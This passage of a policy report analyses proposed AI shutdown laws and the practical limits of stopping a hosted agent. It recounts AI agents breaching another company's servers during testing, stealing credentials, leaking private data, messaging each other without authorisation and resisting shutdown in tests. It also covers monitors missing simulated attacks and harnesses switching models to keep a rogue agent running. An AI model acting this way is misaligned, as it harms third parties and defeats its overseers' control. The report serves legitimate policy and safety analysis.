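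The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, so claimants would no longer have to argue about whether software is a product. It would also create a federal product-liability claim against developers, which attorneys general and injured people could both bring. Courts would still weigh whole designs. Like the House shutdown bill, it will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

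Omri Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020) offers a compromise between liability and a mandate. The law would set a few minimum precautions for AI-based robots, such as monitoring, a built-in emergency brake and continuing support. A company that met them would face only the ordinary rules of negligence and product liability, while one that did not would be liable for the harm its robot caused. Under such a rule, Larkfield could run its agent without a shutdown mechanism and would pay no fine while nothing went wrong, but after an attack it could not cite its excellent confinement as a defense. Developers would know the rule in advance, and regulators would not have to inspect anybody. The compromise still gives too little incentive to take precautions to a company that could not pay for the harm.

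In November four non-profit organisations, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law that Bonta is using. They argue that the companies have no reliable way of controlling their systems, and they want an injunction before the worst harm happens. Private claimants under that law must show that they themselves have lost money or property, which may be difficult for organisations whose main complaint is about a future catastrophe. A legislature can act on that kind of danger before anyone has suffered a loss.

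## The case against a mandate, with disclosure and voluntary pledges instead

Senator Rand Paul's main complaint about the AI Emergency Button Act is that legislators who act before anyone has suffered a loss may not yet understand what they are regulating. Other critics expect a required shutdown mechanism to make companies complacent, burden small developers or help China, and some doubt it would add anything to what the big companies already have. Lighter alternatives include mandatory disclosure, public promises and technical standards.

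### Search engines and prescriptions

Paul told the Senate that AI would be "throughout the economy", so an open-ended mandate could reach search engines as well as dangerous models. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked in the exchange A News reported. The next day, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he told reporters that senators would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day and that Congress should first hear from people who work in it.

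Kennedy thinks his bill is narrower than that. In an interview quoted in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, he said it covers products with "the potential to turn into an independent species". An inspector can look up what a training run cost, but nobody can measure a model's potential to become a species, so a medical software company would still have to guess whether the bill covers it. Kennedy also said that the bill "doesn't put government in charge in any way". RedState's writer replied that it sounded like the government telling companies how to make their products. That is a fair objection, because under a duty to build, the government requires the mechanism even though the company decides when to use it.

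Clear thresholds address much of Paul's objection. A company that checks prescriptions with its own small model would fall far below the House bill's threshold of $100 million in computing. A company that rents a frontier model for the job might count as operating a system that incorporates it, but the bill would still cover it only if it had $500 million in annual revenue from the technology. Google is a harder case, because it uses its Gemini models to answer searches and could well meet both thresholds. It would then have to be able to stop Gemini, though the ordinary list of links could stay up. Paul's objection applies more to the EU's Article 14, which will require a stop control even for a modest hiring tool.

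A shutdown could still affect doctors. If the prescription checker runs on Larkfield's model and Larkfield stops the model, the checker stops too. But an ordinary outage would also stop it, so a hospital that relies on such a tool needs a backup whatever Congress does.

Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. It could examine, for example, how fast a stop needs to be. The worry is that nothing would come of it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met lawmakers and technology executives three years ago to plan AI legislation, but Congress has added no guardrails since, according to Fox News. Kennedy admitted that his bill is imperfect but said his colleagues would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts" (The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*). By late September,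 talks on a broader safety bill between Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had also stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Congress could give Paul most of the hearing he wants without a committee by enacting the duty with clear thresholds and giving the agency a year, rather than 90 days, to consult the industry and write the details. That would not satisfy anyone who doubts the duty would do any good.

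### Would companies stop at the minimum?

In an interview for Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of a "lowest common denominator regulatory standard that everyone just tries to meet". He said companies that might have competed on safety would do only what the government required, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety".

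Thierer's effect would make people less safe only if some developers already do more than the law would require and the law weakens their reasons for doing so. Suppose Larkfield can stop its agent in 2 minutes, because its customers ask about stopping time, while a rival needs an hour. A statute then sets a limit of 15 minutes, so the rival has to improve. Larkfield gets worse only if its customers stop asking, perhaps because they assume that any legal mechanism is a good one. Even if Larkfield slipped to 15 minutes, the two companies' combined stopping time would fall from 62 minutes to 30. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if most of the industry already far exceeded the law's requirements, or if the companies that exceeded them ran by far the most dangerous systems.

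Economic theory doesn't settle whether companies that exceed a minimum standard would slip towards it. Uri Ronnen showed in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) that a minimum standard can push the better company to improve as well, because it wants to stay ahead of rivals that the law has forced to raise their quality. But Tommaso Valletti found in 2000 that a minimum standard does harm in a similar market if companies compete on quantity instead of price.

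US law sets minimum standards for crash protection in cars, and carmakers still compete for five-star ratings and advertise them. They can do so because testers publish scores that measure safety beyond the legal minimum. A shutdown law could likewise have the regulator publish how long each developer took to stop its system in the latest test.

Companies might neglect whatever the law leaves out, and publishing times would not prevent that. If a statute rewards a fast switch but omits monitoring, which was OpenAI's weak point in July, a safety team with a fixed budget has a reason to move people from monitoring to the switch. The public may also take a certified kill switch as a sign that the whole system is safe. These risks count against a bill that requires only the switch, but they are a better argument for adding a duty to monitor than for having no duty at all.

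### Small developers and China

In the earlier example, Larkfield's mechanism cost $6 million a year. For a company at the House bill's revenue threshold, that is easily affordable:

$6 million ÷ $500 million = 1.2% of annual AI revenue

For a company with $20 million in sales, the same mechanism would cost 30% of revenue. Kennedy has not described a threshold, so his bill might cover both companies.

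A small company would probably need something much simpler, though. If its model runs on one rented cluster, it can stop the model by ending the rental. The main expense is having somebody available. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs before holidays and illness, which is a lot for a start-up with ten employees. An on-call rota costs less but responds more slowly. The cost objection is therefore strong against a duty that applies to companies of any size, especially one that demands a response within minutes.

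This argument is weak against a duty that begins at $100 million of computing, because a company that has spent that much can afford $6 million. The computing threshold already protects small developers, so lawmakers do not need the House bill's revenue threshold to do so.

Thierer also worries that a mandate could put American developers at a competitive disadvantage, because "American law does not govern Chinese systems", as he told Reason. He compares AI to commercial drones, for which the United States required years of approvals and paperwork while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market.

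Drone operators had to wait for permission to fly, but under the House bill a developer could release a model without permission as soon as it was ready, provided the developer could turn it off. An extra cost of about 1% of revenue is unlikely to decide a race with China. Chinese companies also have such duties. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop generating illegal content once they discover it, and to restrict or suspend users who break the law. The purpose is largely censorship, but providers need much the same technical controls to comply.

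The drone comparison would fit a licensing system much better. Thierer is right that no American statute can stop copies of Chinese open-weight models running around the world. Foreign customers might also avoid an American model that Washington could order shut down, though their objection would be to shutdown orders rather than to the duty to build a shutdown mechanism.

### If developers can already do it

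Large companies that host their own models can usually stop them, so a mandate may only require what they would do anyway. Thierer accepts that companies sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but he does not think the July breach shows the need for a government mandate. He says the system involved "was directed to do something, and then did it". The breach is poor evidence that developers lack a shutdown capability, because OpenAI had a working one throughout.

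A mandate can hardly be both redundant and ruinous for the same company, because a company that already has a good shutdown mechanism would pay little to comply. But even a redundant law has paperwork and inspection costs, and it would have to find enough missing mechanisms to justify those costs.

Larkfield's numbers give a rough answer. Its mechanism avoids $12 million a year in expected losses and costs $6 million, a net gain of $6 million for each developer that would otherwise go without. Suppose that 5% of covered developers have no working mechanism on a typical day and that the law makes all of them build one. The average gain for each covered developer is:

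5% × $6 million = $300,000 a year

If inspections and paperwork cost more than that per developer, the mandate loses money. If 30% of developers lack a mechanism, the gain rises to $1.8 million and the mandate is probably worthwhile. The 5% would have to include companies whose mechanism has stopped working unnoticed, as well as those that never had one. The share also depends on how the law defines a mechanism, and would be higher if the law required selective suspension.

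Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure, because no law has made them publish it. Lawmakers could find out fairly cheaply by asking.

### What could replace a mandate

The alternatives differ most in what happens to a developer that has no shutdown mechanism and has harmed nobody. The House bill is in the first row for comparison.

| Measure | What a developer must do about shutdown | What a developer could be punished for | Penalty |
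|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Be able to stop its system | Lacking the mechanism | Up to $2 million a day |
| SB 53, committee amendments of July 2025 | Disclose whether it can stop its model | Failing to answer, or lying | Not settled at that stage |
| SB 53 as enacted | Nothing specific | Lying about how it manages risk, or breaking its own published framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
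| White House accord | Nothing specific | Nothing | None |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (pending) | Nothing specific, but federal agencies and contractors must use safeguards for agents | Nothing new, though a contractor could be liable for deceiving the government | Depends on the contract and on other laws |

#### Disclosure in California

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts on frontier AI, and Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 to put their recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July 2025, set out amendments that would require large developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer that answered no would still comply.

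The committee was trying to deal with what it called an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may impose useless safeguards, but if they wait for proof they may act too late. A disclosure rule suits that problem because it produces evidence. A mandate would look less urgent if every large developer reported having a shutdown mechanism, and if several didn't, legislators would know which ones. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even the light approach of SB 53.

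However, a simple yes to whether a company has a shutdown mechanism would not tell anyone much. It could mean that engineers can stop the model in two minutes, or that someone would have to wait until Monday morning to call the cloud company. Asking how long the last shutdown test took would be far more useful.

Disclosure also works mainly by letting customers, such as a bank that reads Larkfield's answer, choose another supplier. That doesn't help Moss, which never bought anything from Larkfield and had no reason to read the disclosure before the agent broke in. Insurers and investors might press Larkfield to protect strangers like Moss, but only to the extent that they expect Larkfield to pay for the harm.

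The law that Newsom signed in September 2025 omits the shutdown question. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the framework need not mention a shutdown capability. The Act also defines those incidents more narrowly than the July draft, which would have counted a loss of control that damaged property. Under the Act, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack that only corrupted Moss's records would not normally qualify.

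But the enacted law is stricter than a pure disclosure rule because a large developer must also comply with the framework it has published. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to comply, even if nobody was hurt.

Suppose that Larkfield's framework contains a promise to keep engineers on duty who can stop any model within 15 minutes, and that Larkfield lets the night shift lapse. It has broken the law even if its agent has behaved perfectly. If Larkfield knew about the lapse and kept telling the public that the engineers were there, it may also have made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the Act forbids separately. (A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is exempt.)

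A competitor that never promised a shutdown mechanism could lack one without violating the law on this point. The law therefore punishes companies for a missing mechanism only if they said they had one, and a cautious lawyer would advise Larkfield to promise less. Larkfield could also delete its existing promise, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Having to explain the deletion publicly might embarrass the company enough to deter it, but otherwise the lawyer's advice is sound.

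Legislators could fix this by adding one sentence that requires every framework to state a maximum stopping time. Developers would choose their own limits, and the attorney general could hold them to those limits. This would largely remove Thierer's worry about a common minimum, although a developer could choose an absurdly long limit.

#### Promises to the White House

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. An order in June told officials to set up a framework under which developers would give the government early access to their strongest models. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of AI models. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.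 Such prosecutions would not have helped Moss, because no person used Larkfield's agent to attack it.

Large developers agreed to the framework in early August, but the administration kept the text private and smaller laboratories were unhappy, according to the headline of Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Their complaint is awkward for critics who oppose a mandate for the sake of small companies, because a start-up can read a statute and hire a lawyer to explain it, but it can't prepare for a text that only its larger competitors have seen.

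The administration did publish its next agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, and the White House posted it the next day. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

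The signatories promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results. None of these commitments mentions a shutdown mechanism. The closest wording, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is that companies should have controls to ensure that problems are "promptly identified and resolved". A company could keep this promise by stopping a model, but it could also resolve the problem in other ways.

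The accord covers the failures that mattered most in July. Each company promised controls to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and OpenAI's failure was in its monitoring. As written, this commitment is broader than the House bill's duty to maintain a switch.

The accord is also much harder to enforce. Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). In practice this means political and reputational pressure, because the accord creates no new offence or fine (Outlook India, *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*). It also doesn't put any agency in charge of checking compliance or require companies to publish their audits, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor.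 If the auditor found that nobody could stop one of the company's models, the board committee would learn of it, but the public might not.

The government might still be able to punish a broken promise under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long done so against companies that broke their own privacy policies. For a first deception, it can usually obtain only an order governing the company's future conduct, with fines if the company later breaks the order. California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is using against OpenAI, also covers misleading statements. Under either law, the government would have to show that the promise was specific enough to be false. It could disprove "we can stop any model within 15 minutes" by timing a shutdown, but it would have trouble disproving a claim of "robust internal controls," which could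 mean almost anything.

The accord states that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". National Law Review describes it as a possible model for a statute in which the government requires controls and independent tests but leaves the technical details to companies and their auditors. A shutdown test could easily be one of those details. Trump has also said that he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, though he has not explained what it would do.

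#### Standards for networks

The Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House on 9 September 2026. The bill would rely on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, describes standards that would help organisations keep an inventory of the AI agents on their networks, verify who built each one and monitor what it does. The standards would also cover how to deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

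That last power is a kind of shutdown mechanism, but the network's operator holds it, not the developer. Moss could use it to remove Larkfield's agent from its network without knowing who made the agent or waiting for anyone at Larkfield to wake up. Hugging Face contained the July intrusion in much the same way. But an agent expelled from one network can attack another until somebody stops the model itself. Network controls and developers' shutdown mechanisms therefore complement each other, and the Alliance for Secure AI supports both this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act.

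For most companies, the standards would be guidance they could ignore without committing an offence, although a victim could cite them in court as evidence of what a careful company does. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The press release mentions no penalty, but contractors already face one under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid is liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

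The Justice Department has used that Act against organisations that lacked the computer security they had promised. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met the cybersecurity requirements in its contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The allegations did not involve a break-in. If Larkfield sold its agent to a federal agency and lied about being able to revoke the agent's access, it could face a similar case before the agent had harmed anyone. If it sold only to private customers, the Stop Rogue AI Act would not require it to have a shutdown mechanism.

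## Whether a shutdown mechanism would work when it is needed

A shutdown mechanism is useful only if it can stop a dangerous system before the system does most of its damage. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, thinks a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*. A hosted agent falls between the two, because the developer can reach the machines that run the model but often can't reach the ones the agent acts on.

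### Stopping a hosted model, step by step

Suppose Larkfield learns at 3 a.m. that its agent is attacking Moss and perhaps other companies. A full shutdown has five steps, and Larkfield can complete only some of them alone.

| Step | Who has to act | What could continue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | Larkfield, and any cloud company that resells the model | Sessions already under way |
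| End running sessions | Larkfield, and the same resellers | Programs the agent has left on other machines, or an agent that switches to another company's model |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Larkfield for those it issued, customers and victims for theirs | Access through credentials that nobody knows the agent has |
| Halt training | Larkfield, or the cloud company that owns the machines | Finished models already in use |
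| Secure the weights | Larkfield, and anyone else who stores a copy | Stolen or published copies |

In June, Anthropic cut off customers' access to both models within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter at 5.21 p.m., as Rozenshtein recounts. Its other models kept running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Restoring access took longer on some platforms than on others. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic gave a date for its own products but promised only to re-enable the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. A developer that sells through other companies also needs a way to cut off access through them, or a contact at each company who can be reached at night.

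To stop the attack on Moss, Larkfield has to end the sessions already under way as well as turn away new customers. The agent then stalls, unless the program around the model, called a harness, can find a replacement model and continue the attack. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines long and can switch from one company's model to another's.

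Nguyen concludes, correctly, that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, but a law can be worthwhile without that guarantee. The replacement model might also refuse to continue. OpenAI says that during the July breach, some of its agents saw what the others were doing to Hugging Face and declined to join in.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent into a computer system. Larkfield can cancel the ones it issued, but it may have to cancel more than it expects, because an agent can start helpers, called sub-agents, and pass its access on to them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework for AI agents in which canceling a credential would also cancel every credential derived from it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from deleting its identity. If a customer's system still lists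 the agent as a trusted user after the session ends, the agent may be able to get back into the system.

Only the owner of a system can do much about stolen credentials. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and later took more from Hugging Face's servers in four regions. OpenAI could not have cancelled any of them. Many organisations would struggle to do their part, too. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, the software company Kiteworks found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. (Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in the result.)

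Larkfield should stop the sessions before it revokes credentials, because a model that is still running can look for new credentials as fast as people cancel the old ones. By 8 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the internal software that its agents had misused and had revoked their credentials. It then resumed its tests, and the agents got back onto the internet the same day.

Halting training is a separate job, because a model can do harm before it has any customers. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message for one another on 12 May, during a training run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the breach, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and kept its largest planned run on hold. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a pause delays training and leaves machines idle but loses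 little work. Oddly, the House bill leaves out halting training.

Securing the weights keeps anyone from restarting or stealing the model during a shutdown, and it preserves evidence. Investigators would lose their best means of finding out what went wrong if a dangerous model were deleted, even though deletion might feel safer. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would therefore require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights and operating records. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends saving logs and a snapshot of the agent's working environment.

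If Larkfield couldn't or wouldn't act, its cloud company could cut off the machines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats this as a way to respond to a loss of control. But the cloud company may know which machines Larkfield rents without knowing what the model is doing on each one. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that a provider could disconnect anything from a single chip to an entire data centre, and that wider cuts disrupt more unrelated work. Data centres also have backup systems that preserve work during an outage (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026), so cutting the power in one place may not be enough.

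Some models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests, as Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, and OpenAI considers the July incident evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls. A developer should therefore run its shutdown mechanism on separate machines, with credentials the agent cannot access, so that it works without the agent's cooperation.

### Slowing a system down instead

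Developers have milder options than a full shutdown. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of them for models already in use, and the House bill uses the term "deployment corrections" for its graduated framework. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need to set thresholds for using these measures and monitor their models continuously.

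Throttling means making the model answer more slowly or less often. Suppose an attack on Moss would take forty seconds at full speed, and that nearly all of this time goes on waiting for the model's next step. If Larkfield slows suspicious sessions a hundredfold, the attack takes:

40 seconds × 100 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

If Larkfield throttled a suspicious session, an engineer could look at it and decide what to do. If the suspicion were wrong, the customer would have had a slow hour but lost no work. But throttling has to begin before the attack does, so Larkfield would have to apply it on weak evidence.

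Disabling one capability might mean stopping the agent from running code while the model continues to answer questions. A hospital that uses Larkfield's model to summarise letters would not be affected. This works only if Larkfield has built the capability to be turned off separately.

Reverting to an earlier version is routine in the cloud business. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers dealt with 15.2% of incidents by undoing a recent change. These were mostly faulty updates and settings, not models behaving dangerously, so the figure is evidence that companies can revert changes, but not that an older model would be safe. For example, when the filters on Anthropic's redeployed Fable 5 block a request, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same software flaws that alarmed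 the government.

Companies' ordinary procedures may also be too slow for an emergency. *Beyond Training* (2026) divides a hosted model's off-switch into four documented procedures, for limiting the rate of use, suspending a customer, retiring a version and closing the platform. OpenAI normally emails customers before it retires a model and gives them time to move. This notice helps customers when a retirement is routine, but it would delay an emergency shutdown.

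The main drawback of having so many options is that somebody has to choose one. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to ask where an incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, and who controls that measure. Those are sensible questions, but answering them takes time. If the danger is serious, Larkfield might do better to suspend every session with network access, then restore customers one by one as it clears them.

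### Copies that nobody can recall

None of these steps works on an open-weight model on a stranger's computer. SB 1047 therefore limited its shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models either. In a CNBC interview that his office republished, he called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they want once they have it. He did not rule out adding them to an alert system later.

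Legislators could have required developers to shut down every copy of a model, but that would amount to a ban on publishing weights, because nobody who publishes them could comply. Such a ban would raise a much larger argument about research, competition and who gets to use AI. Excluding open-weight models keeps that argument separate from the one about shutdown mechanisms.

The exclusion still weakens the law. When Anthropic investigated the bypass that led to the June order, it found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks, but anyone with a copy of Kimi could still use it to find those flaws. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to match its July agents soon. A shutdown mechanism may therefore give society control over a capability for only a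 few months, until someone publishes another model that has it.

How much this matters depends on why a system is dangerous. A criminal who expects Larkfield to cut him off can download a model instead, so the mandate does little against deliberate misuse once a good enough open-weight model exists. It can do more against accidents, because an agent that goes wrong without anyone intending it runs on whatever model its user chose, and that will often be a hosted one.

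The incidents behind the current bills, at three companies, all involved models that the developer was still running itself and could have stopped. Axios reported that after the July breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. The newest capabilities usually appear first in such tests, when people understand them least. The open-weight exclusion therefore considerably narrows the purpose of a shutdown law but doesn't defeat it.

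The strongest open-weight models need a lot of computing power, which many users rent, so cloud companies could shut down some copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system is confined to data centres. But legislators would have to go further than SB 1047's duty on cluster operators to cover customers who rent only a few machines.

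A developer can also choose when to give up control. If Larkfield offers a new model only as a hosted service for its first six months, it can still stop the model when customers discover a problem.

### Why an automatic trigger shouldn't stop a whole service

An automatic trigger could stop a hosted agent without waiting for a person to act, but dangerous sessions are hard to pick out because they are rare. Suppose customers run one billion sessions a day on Larkfield's model and 100 of these are dangerous. Suppose also that Larkfield's detector catches 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others.

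True alarms: 100 × 99% = 99 a day

False alarms: 999,999,900 × 0.1% = about 1,000,000 a day

Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real, even though nothing is wrong with the detector. Harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by ten million to one, so even a tiny error rate on harmless sessions produces far more false alarms than true ones.

If any alarm shut down Larkfield's whole service, about 12 false alarms a second would keep the model from ever running. If each alarm suspended only the session that caused it, the detector would interrupt one harmless session in a thousand. Customers would complain, but most could tolerate the interruptions if Larkfield restored their sessions quickly.

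People could not do the restoring by hand. Checking a million alarms a day at five minutes each would take more than 83,000 hours, or over 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A second detector, equally accurate and making unrelated mistakes, would cut the list to about 98 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, which a dozen people could check. But the two detectors' mistakes are likely to be related, since both would mistake a customer testing its own defences for an attacker.

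The 99% figure is also generous. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time, according to Axios. Larkfield could make its detector more sensitive, but that would suspend more harmless sessions.

Whether frequent false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. After the June order, it added a filter that stops the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also flags more ordinary programming work. Anthropic can tolerate these mistakes because the customer gets a notice and an answer from the older model, but it could not tolerate them if each one turned off Fable 5 for everybody.

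A trigger for stopping the whole service would have to detect something connecting the alarms, such as hundreds of sessions contacting the same victim, because a sudden burst of alarms could be false. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack, according to Perez, and Larkfield's detector would produce roughly that many false alarms in an ordinary minute. Even if the alarms were connected, a person should probably confirm the decision to stop the service.

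Automatic shutdown suits internal testing much better. If Larkfield runs 10,000 test sessions a day, the same detector gives about ten false alarms a day, and stopping a test interrupts no customers. The July breach began during internal testing that ran without the monitors OpenAI used on much of its other work. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and tests where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A law would avoid most of the false-alarm problem if it required automatic triggers for such tests and let commercial services choose their own.

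### What a shutdown can break

Anthropic complained in June that the government had forced it to recall a model used by "hundreds of millions of people". The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that British hospitals had been piloting it and companies had been testing it (CXM, 2026). Companies had no warning, and those without a fallback faced an outage of unknown length (cloudmagazin, 2026). But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it heavily. Shutting down a model that hospitals had used for a year would do much more damage.

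Some of the damage would come from work left half done. If Larkfield stopped its agent partway through moving a hospital's appointments to a new database, some appointments would be in the old database and some in the new one, and in the morning the staff wouldn't know which to trust. Perez compares this to industrial process plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release of dangerous material it was meant to prevent, so operators shut equipment down in a set order.

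An AI developer could do something similar by stopping suspicious sessions at once and giving the rest ten minutes to reach a safe point. An undetected attacker would also get those ten minutes. The delay may be worth that risk for a power company's control system, but it is not for a tool that drafts marketing emails.

Customers can reduce the damage by preparing. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that organisations should avoid depending on one provider and find alternative models in advance. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, said smaller companies are the most exposed because they more often rely on a single model.

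But this good advice makes shutdowns less effective. A harness that switches to a rival's model during an outage would keep a rogue agent running as well as a hospital's booking system. Customers need to know whether the model has crashed or Larkfield has stopped it because agents built on it are dangerous. The House bill would require a company to notify operators and users, as far as practicable, when the government orders a shutdown, but not when the company stops a model on its own initiative, which will probably happen more often.

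Some opponents fear far worse than lost work, as the title of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) shows. A switch could do great harm if, for example, a hacker used it to turn off a model that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on. That danger already exists wherever a company can stop its own model, and a mandate would increase it only if it created new ways for attackers to gain access. Larkfield could reduce the risk by letting one engineer suspend an account but requiring two to stop the whole service.

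The harm from shutdowns is a strong argument for precise mechanisms but a weaker one for having no mechanism at all. A company without one would still have to act in an emergency, and cutting off whole data centres would hurt many more bystanders than a precise shutdown would.

### Harm that is over before anyone acts

A shutdown prevents harm only if the alarm, the decision and the stop together take less time than the attack. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets this as a requirement for any action that affects safety. Suppose that Larkfield's alarm sounds after 5 minutes, that its staff use the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm, and that the switch takes 2 minutes:

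5 + 30 + 2 = 37 minutes

Larkfield prevents about 90% of the attack on Moss if it lasts six hours, but none of it if it lasts ten minutes. An instant switch would shorten the delay by only 2 minutes, while staff who could decide in 5 minutes would shorten it by 25. Legislators who set a maximum stopping time may therefore well be regulating the shortest of the three delays.

OpenAI's agents had administrator-level control in several groups of Hugging Face's machines within about a day of first running commands on its servers. They eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, Axios reported. Stopping them within an hour or two would have prevented most of this. When OpenAI began to stop them, they had just gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so stopping them at that point mainly benefited OpenAI.

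Shutting down a system cannot undo some kinds of harm. During the breach, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Stopping the agents could not retrieve the data from anyone who had downloaded it. The same would be true of stolen medical records or model weights.

Only a shutdown mechanism that needs no human approval is useful against very fast attacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an Nvidia hardware design that the company says can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area. Enforcing a boundary this way should cause fewer false alarms than using a detector that estimates whether a session is dangerous, since the agent either crosses the boundary or doesn't. But it gives no protection inside the boundary. If Moss had hired Larkfield's agent and given it access to the booking records, the agent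 could have corrupted them all without leaving its permitted area.

### A switch as a first step

Several specialists support a shutdown mechanism but think it is not enough on its own. Guccione told ITPro that a shutdown mechanism would not make AI secure or address every risk, though it would set an emergency baseline for developers. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute considers the idea of a single switch reductive because so many technologies depend on one another.

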